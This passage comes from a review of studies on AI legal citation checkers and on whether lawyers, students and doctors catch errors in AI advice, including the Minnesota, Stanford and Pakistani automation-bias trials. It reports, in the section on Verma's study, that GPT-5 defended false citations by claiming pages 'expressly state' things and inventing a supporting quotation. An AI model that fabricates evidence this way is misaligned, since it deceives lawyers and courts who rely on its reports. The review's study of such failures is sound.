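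The tasks differ, which may explain why these figures are so far from 97%. Demir and Canbaz's models could search a whole opinion for a supporting sentence, while Verma's had to detect that a single page lacked one, even though the page was about the right dispute and often the right legal doctrine. A wrong page number may do little harm if the case supports the claim elsewhere. But a model that accepts a page because it is on the right topic may also accept a case for that reason.

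A few of the changed pages may have supported the claim by chance. Three legal analysts judged a small sample and agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. Verma did not measure how many errors lawyers would catch under the same conditions, so we can't tell from the study whether they would do better.

The models also raised false alarms. On briefs, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 82% of the citations to wrong pages and flagged 14.4% of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 54% and flagged 5.4%. In a brief with thirty citations, one of them to the wrong page, GPT-5.4 would probably catch the error but raise about four false alarms. Opus 4.6 would raise one or two and have a slightly better than even chance of catching the error.

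Verma also read the explanations GPT-5 gave when it missed an error. In about two thirds of them, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it does not. In one example, a brief quoted a decision for the principle that courts must read statements in context, and Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371. Page 371 is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it with a quotation of its own that is not on the page. A lawyer who read that explanation instead of the page would see an invented quotation offered as support for a false citation.

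Verma then told the models to look for the quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched. Every model caught 7 to 36 percentage points more of the wrong pages but also flagged 1 to 25 points more of the correct citations.

An ordinary text search might have done better on quotations. Most of the changed citations came with a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words did not appear on the page. A text search would have exposed most of these, provided it allowed for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers add.

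All three studies of checkers used models older than the newest in the Thai test, so their results probably understate what current software can do. GPT-5, for example, caught clearly more wrong pages than GPT-4.1. But GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer than GPT-5.

### Free and paid databases

Automatic checkers can wrongly flag citations that they cannot find. Liu and colleagues' briefs contained 27,949 different citations, and CourtListener's lookup failed on 2,854 of them, about one in ten. Most of those used numbers assigned by Westlaw or LexisNexis. The researchers left these citations unaltered, so any warning about them was a false alarm. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of those in the test, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code flagged about 11%. The systems with fewer false alarms searched elsewhere before deciding.

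*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how much a measured error rate can depend on the database used to check citations. Four commercial models answered 100 questions on Ukrainian law, and Ovcharov checked the statutes they cited against a database built from court decisions. In this check, 15% to 21% of the citations seemed to be invented. Ten weeks later, with a far larger version of the database, the figure for the same answers was 0.1% to 1.1%. All 54 articles flagged using the first version were real.

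Missing page numbers cause a similar problem. In Liu and colleagues' test, a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain why even GPT-5 found only about half of the wrong page numbers. American court opinions are in the public domain, but the commercial services that hold the missing page numbers can charge up to $100 per query, and the federal courts' system charges by the page. CourtListener is free but does not show whether a later court has overruled a decision.

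People who check citations with free sources run into the same limits as the software. If the software flags a case that has only a Westlaw number, a self-represented litigant may have no affordable way to find out whether the warning is right. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001. Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal that expected a party to check the cases an AI had supplied with "a simple search on CanLII". An American court can't reasonably expect that of someone who has only free sources.

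Paid databases make mistakes too. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both Westlaw and Lexis added the text of the fake *Varghese* decision in June 2023, because Judge Castel had attached it to his ruling in *Mata*. They also added links from it to other fake cases. The publishers removed the text within days and now put warnings on rulings that discuss invented authorities. But both have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same citation, so a working link does not prove that a citation is genuine.

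### Which checks still need a lawyer

With a complete database, software can do most of the work of confirming that a case exists and that its name matches its citation. A paralegal or a layperson could handle most of the warnings. The software can also compare quotations with the source, and it could check their page numbers if it had the printed pages. The main obstacle is access to the documents. Lawyers lose little of importance if they stop doing these checks by hand, provided someone runs the software and follows up on its warnings.

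Software can help a human reader catch misrepresented cases, but it can't yet replace that reader. GPT-5 missed about one in six of these cases. Using several models would help, since all seven models misjudged only 8 of Demir and Canbaz's 3,396 claims, but each extra model is likely to add false alarms that someone has to check. The length of real briefs is also a problem. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the short excerpts, and the longest brief Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

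The tests also leave out much of what an experienced lawyer checks. Researchers need questions with clear answers, so they change a page number or reverse a holding. Verma's test does not cover whether a decision binds the court, how closely its facts match those of the case at hand, or whether a later case has overruled it. None of the three tests of checkers measures whether the software detects when a brief omits the decision that defeats its argument.

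A lawyer who reads only the citations that the software flags will miss some of the hardest errors. Suppose a brief misrepresents two real cases and the software has an 83.2% chance of catching each one, which was GPT-5's rate. There is a 31% chance that it will miss at least one, and the lawyer would have to read cases the software did not flag to find the error.

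## Controlled experiments with law students and law professors

A lawyer who has to read the cases behind a brief may now start from an AI summary of them. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has run several experiments with different colleagues on how such help affects people's work. In the main trials, they chose at random who would work with AI, so a large difference between the groups reflects the tool rather than the kind of person who chooses to use it.

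### Work done with AI

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported the first such trial, run in 2023 with GPT-4. According to the abstract on beSpacific, sixty Minnesota students learned to use the model and then drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo, with or without its help. Graders did not know who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where it did help, the weakest students gained most. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), a separate study of law school exams, found that GPT-4 raised scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays, and that the strongest students did worse with it.

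GPT-4 is long out of date. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two products from 2024, and first posted their results in March 2025. One was o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before answering. The other was Vincent AI, a research tool from the company vLex that answers from a database of legal sources. The 127 students came from Minnesota and Michigan and completed six assignments each. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that each student did two without AI and two with each tool. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the main results:

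| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gain on the four assignments that improved | about 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved on five of the six assignments | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Hallucinations in the submitted work | 11 | 3 |

The quality gains were mostly in clarity, organisation and professional tone. Evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview helped when students had to analyse a single document provided to them. Better writing without a clear gain in accuracy makes a draft harder to review, because it removes some of the clumsiness that might have prompted a reviewer to look something up.

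If all 127 students finished, each tool was used for 254 submissions, with one hallucination for every 23 assignments using o1-preview and one for every 85 using Vincent. vLex claims in its announcement, *Ready for Primetime*, that Vincent "hallucinates even less than human researchers". The summary of *AI-Powered Lawyering* published by the Centre for the Governance of AI is more cautious and puts Vincent's users roughly level with students who had no AI. With counts this small, a difference of one or two errors means very little.

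The counts also cover only the errors that students left in. Eleven hallucinations would reach the grader whether o1-preview invented twelve and the students removed one, or it invented a hundred and they removed eighty-nine. The students would be very poor checkers in the first case and fairly good ones in the second. To work out the share of errors that people catch, researchers also need to know how many were in the drafts to begin with.

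The students were poor judges of how much the tools had helped them. GIPA's *The research synthesis* (2026), a review of about fifty papers and essays on AI and education, reports that they rated AI equally helpful on all six assignments, although its measured benefit ranged from substantial to none. They underrated o1-preview most on the assignments where it had improved their work most. People who can't tell where AI helped may also have trouble telling where it made their work worse, though the trial did not test that directly.

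In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students different forms of assistance. AI highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% without lowering the quality of their work, while AI summaries made no difference. A student who follows highlights still reads the court's own words, as a cite check requires.

### The Minnesota experiment

All of these trials measured work that people did while they had the tool. In April 2026 Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen, published *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, a trial that took the tool away halfway through. About a hundred second- and third-year students did four tasks in a session of roughly three hours and could earn money for doing well.

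Each student played a junior lawyer whose boss wanted a memo on an unfamiliar rule about servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that stay attached to goods when they change hands. The students had to combine five supplied sources into a single account of the rule and its exceptions, not just summarise each one. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, quotes the instructions.

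Half of the students used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model among the best available at the time of the trial in autumn 2025. The other half had only the sources. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview published in May 2026, Schwarcz says the researchers told the Gemini group to upload the sources, ask for a synthesis, read the sources themselves, check the synthesis against them, and ask Gemini about anything unclear or thin.

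| Task | Time limit | Who had AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis: a memo setting out the rule | 75 minutes | One group | AI group scored about 60% higher |
| Comprehension: six multiple-choice questions, closed book | 10 minutes | Nobody | 3.88 and 3.86 correct answers on average |
| Application: a memo applying the rule to new facts | 60 minutes | Nobody | AI group scored 24% higher |
| Revision of the application memo | 20 minutes | Everybody | Weak memos improved and strong ones got worse |

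The researchers preregistered a prediction, based on work outside law, that the AI group would do worse once it lost the AI. In one experiment that GIPA describes, 83% of people who had written an essay with ChatGPT could not correctly quote a single sentence from it just afterwards, compared with 11% of those who had written without ChatGPT. Schwarcz expected the law students to coast in the same way, then find themselves "at sea" when they had to reason alone. He and his colleagues designed the experiment to detect this, so the contrary result is more convincing than it would be from people who had set out to defend AI.

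The effect on the first task was very large. The law school's summary, *Research Insights*, gives the gain as 50% to 70%, and GIPA gives it as 1.20 standard deviations. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, an Indian law firm, reports that the average student without AI was at the 25th percentile for quality and the average student with AI was at the 71st.

The two groups scored almost identically on the comprehension test (p = 0.935), which rules out a collapse in understanding in the AI group. But the test had only six questions, so it could have missed a modest loss. The margin of error on the difference, estimated from the p-value, is very roughly half a question either way, so the AI group could have understood about an eighth less, or an eighth more, than the other group.

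### Better understanding or better notes

Schwarcz attributes the AI group's surprising 24% lead on the application task to a better understanding of the rule. He argues that Gemini helped students develop this understanding and that they retained it when they could no longer use Gemini. As evidence, he points out that the lead disappears once the analysis controls for the quality of each student's synthesis memo.

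A simpler explanation is that the AI group could still use Gemini's work after losing access to Gemini itself. Students could consult their own synthesis memos while writing the application memo, and the AI group's synthesis memos were much better because Gemini had helped write them. If these students had understood the law better, they should also have done better on the closed-book test, but they didn't. The statistical adjustment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a good synthesis memo would account for the lead whether students remembered its contents or looked them up.

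The researchers could distinguish between the two explanations with a fairly easy change to the experiment. They could take the memos away before the application task, or give some students in the control group a memo from the AI group. If the control students given a memo then performed as well as the AI group, the memos would explain the gap.

The distinction hardly matters for a lawyer writing a brief, because she will have her notes with her, but it matters a great deal for one checking a brief. Someone who understands the rule can notice when a draft gets it wrong, whereas someone who compares the draft with notes from the same AI may miss an error that appears in both. The notes in this trial were mostly sound, and Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reports that the AI group's work contained no more hallucinations than the other group's. A wrong synthesis might have carried over into the application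 memo just as a good one did.

The time limit may also have put the students without AI at a disadvantage. A reader of *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that nobody could absorb the materials and write a memo in 75 minutes. Schwarcz replied that the packet was only 12 pages, that the memo was to be about 750 words, and that the team had tested the time limit beforehand. Students without AI took 69.46 minutes on average, which he thought showed they had enough time. But with an average that close to the limit, many students probably ran up against it. The AI group averaged about 61 minutes, so part of Gemini's benefit may have been more time to think, though nobody recorded how either group divided its time between reading and writing.

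Schwarcz answered, correctly, that lawyers work under deadlines too. He thought the trial's most artificial feature was how much guidance the students got. A partner in a law firm doesn't normally hand over the right five sources, split the job into stages and explain how to use the AI at each one. He suspects this structure is one reason the students learned as much as they did, and he advises lawyers to give AI small, well-defined pieces of a project. This structure also limits what the trial can show about cases like *Mata*, where a lawyer asked ChatGPT to find the law as well as explain it.

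### Strong drafts that got worse

In the last 20 minutes, everyone used Gemini to revise the application memo. According to GIPA, the lowest scorer gained 1.91 points and the highest lost 8.08, with gains turning to losses at about the average score. The researchers had expected all the memos to improve, the weak ones most.

This is the closest the experiment comes to testing whether people check AI's work. The students with the best memos had just shown that they could analyse the problem well without AI, but they then handed in something worse. Schwarcz speculates that they were tired and short of time, and that Gemini made small changes of wording that blurred their meaning. Writers easily miss such changes in their own work because they read what they meant to write. If he is right, these students knew enough to reject the changes but did not use that knowledge, and more legal training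 would not have helped.

Chance probably explains some of the pattern too. A memo may score highest partly because it is good and partly because the grader happened to like it. If someone regraded the same memos unchanged, the highest scores would tend to fall and the lowest to rise. Comparing the AI revisions with revisions students made on their own would show how much of the decline Gemini caused, but no group revised without it.

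Earlier trials do not settle the question either. The strongest students did worse with GPT-4, but Schwarcz says that o1-preview and Vincent helped strong and weak students alike. He concludes that the harm may be specific to revising finished work in a hurry. Many lawyers would consider such revision one of the safer uses of AI, since they have already done the thinking. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, Rollo used Perplexity partly to condense his arguments.

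### Three hours and a career

The Minnesota experiment is good evidence against one version of the deskilling argument, that starting a task with AI leaves people unable to finish it alone. It provides almost no evidence about whether lawyers lose judgment over years of not doing the work, because three hours is too short for that to happen. Schwarcz says in the interview that there is no data on long-term effects and that he still regards them as the biggest risk.

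The students had also finished at least a year of law school, much of it presumably spent reading cases without AI, and they could use that training to question what Gemini told them. A first-year student who had relied on AI from the beginning might not get the same benefit. Schwarcz bans AI in his own first-year classes for this reason, although he admits that he has no evidence for the policy. He expects experienced lawyers to lose less because their skills are "already baked in", but this is also a guess. He has not found the money to test it, because paying a hundred practising lawyers for three hours costs far more than paying students.

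His main advice is to use AI where you are well placed to judge the result. This is sensible, but a lawyer who has lost her feel for an area of law, or never had one, is badly placed to know that she shouldn't use AI there. The students who thought AI equally helpful on every assignment give some reason to worry about this.

### Professors who preferred the AI's answers

A study led by Stanford Law School, published in June 2026, raises the possibility that experts know no more than AI on some questions. Arguments about deskilling usually assume that experts start out knowing more and may gradually lose that advantage.

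Professors from 14 law schools wrote forty questions of the kind that first-year students ask about contract law. ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* reports that the professors answered them, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from documents the user supplies. Sixteen professors then compared answers in pairs without knowing the source of each. In 2,918 comparisons, they preferred the AI's answer about 75% of the time. Each professor preferred it more than half the time, according to ThePrint, and they also preferred the AI's answers on hypotheticals, which require students to apply a rule to new facts.

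A preference for long, tidy answers does not fully explain why the professors favored the AI's answers, because the researchers matched them to the human ones in length and structure. The researchers also asked the professors whether each answer might mislead or confuse a student. Stanford University (2026) reports that the professors flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers.

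Suppose, purely for illustration, that these were true error rates on yes-or-no questions, and that the professor and the AI made their mistakes independently. Out of 1,000 questions:

| | Professor right | Professor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 849 | 116 |
| AI wrong | 31 | 4 |

The professor and the AI disagree on 147 questions, and the AI is right on 116 of them. If the professor replaced the AI's answer with their own each time, the number of wrong answers would rise from 35 to 120. But the disagreements include 31 of the AI's 35 mistakes. If the professor instead checked the sources after each disagreement, and the sources settled the point, only 4 mistakes would remain.

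So a checker who would answer fewer questions correctly than the AI on her own can still be very useful if she looks things up instead of relying only on her judgment. She must also form her own view before reading the AI's answer, or at least independently of it. A professor who would have answered correctly but is persuaded by a fluent explanation for a wrong answer contributes nothing. If professors and the AI get the same hard questions wrong, perhaps because both learned from the same textbooks, the professors would miss more than 4 mistakes.

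The real figures are harder to interpret than the invented ones. Sarath Sanga of Yale, a co-author, says that law often has no right answer and that the study tested whether AI could meet the standard lawyers apply to each other's arguments. A flag is therefore a professor's opinion. An answer that was wrong in a way no professor noticed would count as harmless, and if AI's mistakes are better disguised than people's, the 3.5% figure makes the AI look better than it is. The study can't rule this out, because it relies on the expert judgment whose reliability is in question.

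First-year contract law is also a relatively easy subject for a language model. Textbooks, outlines and past exams cover it exhaustively, and the answers don't depend on a client's documents or a particular court's recent rulings. A litigator checking a brief often has information the model lacks, such as what a witness said. The study undermines the habit of treating an expert's approval as proof that an answer is correct, at least on standard questions, but it doesn't show that AI answers legal questions better than lawyers in general.

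### Planting errors in legal drafts

None of these trials gave people a legal draft with known errors and counted how many they found, which is the main gap in the experimental evidence on lawyers. Quality scores combine the AI's contribution with the person's, and the hallucination counts in *AI-Powered Lawyering* cover only the errors left in the final work. Liu and colleagues planted errors in briefs, but they were testing software.

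An essay by Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argues that lawyers, especially junior ones, often struggle to understand an AI's answer on a complex or unfamiliar issue well enough to evaluate it. This is a plausible reason why many lawyers have been slow to adopt AI. A trial with planted errors could establish how common the difficulty is.

Outside law, GIPA describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI while answering short reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Access to the AI raised their accuracy by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15 when the AI was wrong. Their confidence rose even when the AI had misled them, and paying them for correct answers did not eliminate the effect. These puzzles differ from legal briefs, though, and the participants had no database to search and no licence at stake.

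The Minnesota materials would suit this kind of trial well. Researchers could give each participant an AI synthesis of the five sources with a few deliberate faults, such as an invented quotation, a holding stretched beyond what the court decided, or an omitted exception. The packet is short enough for everyone to read in full. By logging which sources each person opened and asking a follow-up question to be answered without the AI draft, researchers could distinguish people who didn't check from those who overlooked the fault and those who couldn't have recognised it.

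A trial would need only about 80 people in each group, by the usual statistical standards, to tell a group that catches 80% of errors from one that catches 60%. This assumes each person sees one error, and the trial would need fewer people if each saw several. The main expense would be recruiting practising lawyers and testing the same ones again after a few years of working with AI. Medical researchers have already run trials in which doctors received deliberately wrong advice from an AI.

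## Experiments on whether doctors notice wrong AI advice

In these trials, doctors work on cases whose correct answers the researchers know. Some doctors receive AI advice with planted errors, and the researchers compare their answers with those of doctors who receive correct advice.

Researchers also need to know how often doctors reject good advice, because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every error and still be useless as a checker. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on complex written cases and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access may have scored lower than GPT-4 alone because they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test this.

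### Faulty advice from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

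Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given faulty ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). The top-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with faulty ones.

These averages appear to cover all six cases, which would hide part of the effect. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group's share of correct diagnoses on the other three would have been about 29 points lower, at roughly 62%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The advice could not have misled the rest, so its effect on those who read it was probably larger still.

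Sánchez points out that every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, only that it did not solve the problem. The trial also had no group that worked without AI. The 14-point difference therefore combines any harm from wrong recommendations with the loss of help from right ones.

### Harm compared with no advice

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, measures the benefit of right AI advice separately from the harm of wrong advice. Participants diagnosed each image before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Without the initial diagnoses, the study would have shown a difference of about 18 points between right and wrong advice, but not that only about a quarter of it came from wrong advice lowering accuracy.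 Students gained almost as much from right advice as the whole group did (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from wrong advice (9.6 points).

An AI can also do harm by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have been reassured when no prompt appeared. The study is small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but it compared the same readers with and without AI, so the AI's lack of help on these cancers can't by itself explain the fall.

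The legal equivalent is a draft that omits a court decision that defeats its argument. No one has tested this with lawyers, but if they react as these readers did, a confident AI draft could make them less likely to think of that decision than if they had started without a draft.

### Experience

In the best-known experiment of this kind, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested grade for each mammogram, which they thought came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the grades up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

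A newer trial, at Ankara University, used written descriptions instead of images. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training to be specialists) 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. About half of the estimates the residents saw were wrong, by at least 33 percentage points. The residents graded each case and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

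| Readers | Correct with right AI advice | Correct with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 study, grades: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 2023 study, grades: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 2023 study, grades: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Ankara, recommendations: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Ankara, recommendations: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Less experienced readers were easier to mislead in both studies. But the very experienced radiologists in the 2023 study got fewer than half of the grades right when the suggestion was wrong, while the advanced residents in Ankara, who were still in training, were hardly affected.

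The tasks probably explain much of this. In Ankara the text already described what the images showed, and a resident only had to know what the description meant. The wrong estimates were also far off. On a scale of 1 to 5, advanced residents' median confidence in them was 1, and early-stage residents' was 3. Experience seems to protect people best when the evidence clearly contradicts the AI, and less well when they have to make a fine judgment from an image.

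Even when the AI's estimate was correct, early-stage residents put only 57.3% of the cases in the right BI-RADS group. Some of their errors therefore came from not knowing how to grade a breast lesion, which being more sceptical of AI would not fix.

The advanced residents had more years of training and had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, so the trial can't separate the effect of general experience from that of training in the subject. The distinction matters in law, where Steven Schwartz had practised for about thirty years before he researched the federal bankruptcy question in *Mata*. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of doctors diagnosing cases with AI, years of experience made no significant difference to scores.

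### The Lancaster study

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, tested whether people treat advice differently when they think it comes from an AI. The study, led from Lancaster University, recruited 295 people through an online platform, and the paper does not describe them as professionals. Participants judged whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Each face came with a prediction labelled as an AI's or a human's, and half of the predictions were wrong.

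The label made no significant difference overall. On average, participants agreed with the AI's prediction for 48.4 of the 80 faces and with the human's for 46.9. Across both groups, they were right about 76% of the time when the prediction was right and 57% when it was wrong. People in an earlier study had scored 67% without guidance, so correct predictions raised accuracy about as much as wrong ones lowered it.

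Attitudes did matter among those who thought the advice came from an AI. People with fewer misgivings about AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Pearson and colleagues measured this ability with *d′*, on which 0 is guessing and 3 is nearly perfect. The group averaged 0.87, and each extra point on a five-point attitude scale went with a drop of 0.19. If people have no leaning towards either answer, their expected accuracy is

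accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A drop from 0.87 to 0.68 then lowers accuracy from about 67% to 63%, which is a fairly small effect.

Attitudes to AI had no significant effect among people who thought the advice was human. Sophie Nightingale, one of the researchers, told Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that AI guidance "has a quite specific ability to engender biases". That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the difference between the groups is not significant. The effect also appeared only for answers to negative statements, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister", and not for enthusiasm about AI's benefits. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount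 whether they were told it came from an AI or a human expert.

Participants in the Lancaster study also misjudged how much they relied on the guidance. Those who said they always used it agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces.

### Time pressure and forming a view first

People rely more on a machine when they are in a hurry, but it is less clear whether they accept more of its errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system. When the system was wrong, seeing its answer cut their accuracy by 44% under high time pressure, 45% under medium pressure and 31% under low pressure. The differences between these levels could be due to chance, because the system made only two errors at each one. Most participants failed to correct its errors even with plenty of time.

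A common proposal is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* compared this with showing the AI's opinion first. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who saw it second averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI scored 87% on its own, so following it was usually a good idea. When the AI is better than the people using it, a procedure that makes them more independent will tend to look bad, even if it helps them catch the AI's rare mistakes.

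Other experiments suggest that people often abandon a correct view when a machine disagrees. Scientific American describes a simulation of drone warfare in which participants classified images as civilians or enemy combatants and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Their first answers were mostly accurate, but they usually reversed them when the robot disagreed. The radiography participants also answered before receiving feedback, and wrong feedback lowered their accuracy.

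Answering before seeing the AI's advice at least shows doctors where they disagree with it, but that helps only if they then recheck the evidence instead of deferring to the AI.

### Explanations, warnings and traffic lights

How an AI presents a wrong answer can affect whether doctors follow it. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning from the AI improved their accuracy most. A differential diagnosis, which lists several possible conditions, made them more likely to follow incorrect advice. Perhaps listing alternatives gives the impression that the AI has already ruled them out.

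Step-by-step reasoning gives a doctor individual claims to check against the image, but explanations don't reliably help. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. A legal example comes from Verma's test of citation checkers, in which GPT-5 defended a false citation with a quotation it had invented.

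Warnings have had limited effects. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. Scientific American describes a Boston University study in which students were warned that ChatGPT summarised academic sources poorly and had trouble with complex maths. The students checked the summaries more often but not the maths, partly because some trusted ChatGPT's mathematical ability and partly because they were short of time. Being caught doesn't always change people's behaviour either. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite another made-up case and then, as one justice noted, cited one in the next sentence.

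A more specific warning worked better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a study by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the Pakistani trial. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy score and a coloured traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

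The trial tested the cues together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect, because it showed doctors which recommendations to doubt, whereas an average accuracy figure is the same for every case.

The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for other language models to share them. ChatGPT's own mistakes may come from gaps or misleading patterns in text that many models learned from, so the other models might give a green light to the same wrong answer. Demir's precaution of accepting a legal answer only when a second model agrees has the same weakness.

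### Errors that a lawyer can look up

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI about a mammogram often has no immediate way to find out who is right, whereas a lawyer who doubts that a case exists or that a quotation is accurate can look it up. The high error rates among radiologists should therefore not apply to lawyers who check.

But people do not always use the sources available to them. The doctors in Pakistan could consult ordinary medical references and still did worse with faulty advice. They had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, which may have discouraged them from checking, whereas a lawyer often has days. The lawyers in the court records mostly had access to a database but did not open the cases. The mammography experiments provide little evidence about this kind of neglect, because every participant had the image on the screen and had to grade it.

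These experiments are more relevant when a brief misrepresents a real case than when it cites one that doesn't exist. The lawyer has the opinion in front of her, as the radiologist has the image, and must judge whether it supports the AI's claim. The Ankara cases are the closest comparison because they were in writing. Senior lawyers often give the cite check to a junior colleague or a paralegal, as Richard Rollo did in *Leiske v. Kidd*. That is reasonable for confirming that cases exist, but the early-stage residents' results suggest it is risky for deciding what a case means.

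The trials also contained far more errors than most professional work. Between 30% and 50% of the AI's advice was wrong in the mammography, Ankara and Lancaster experiments, compared with 6.57% of GPT-5.1's case citations in the test by Liu and colleagues. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so the participants may have been more alert than lawyers would be. But they may also have been less careful, because their answers affected no real patient and no opposing side would search their work for mistakes.

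Reviewing a draft can work well when the reviewer already knows what it should contain. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who dictated a note can compare it with what she remembers saying. The paper also reports that omissions are harder to find.

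A lawyer can put herself in a similar position by researching the main legal question before she reads the AI's draft. She can then compare her list of cases with the draft's, and a decision that appears only on hers may be one the draft should have cited. This takes much of the time the draft was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for the few points the case depends on.

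## Field studies of skill loss in medicine, accounting and aviation

The trials of wrong AI advice were too short for anyone to lose a skill through disuse. The best-known attempt to measure such a loss involved doctors at four Polish clinics who search the bowel for growths that may turn into cancer.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the camera back out. The main targets are adenomas, growths that can become cancerous and that the doctor can usually remove on the spot. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, links higher rates to fewer later bowel cancers and fewer deaths from them. AI tools mark suspected growths on the live video, but no randomised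 trial has yet shown that they reduce cancer or deaths.

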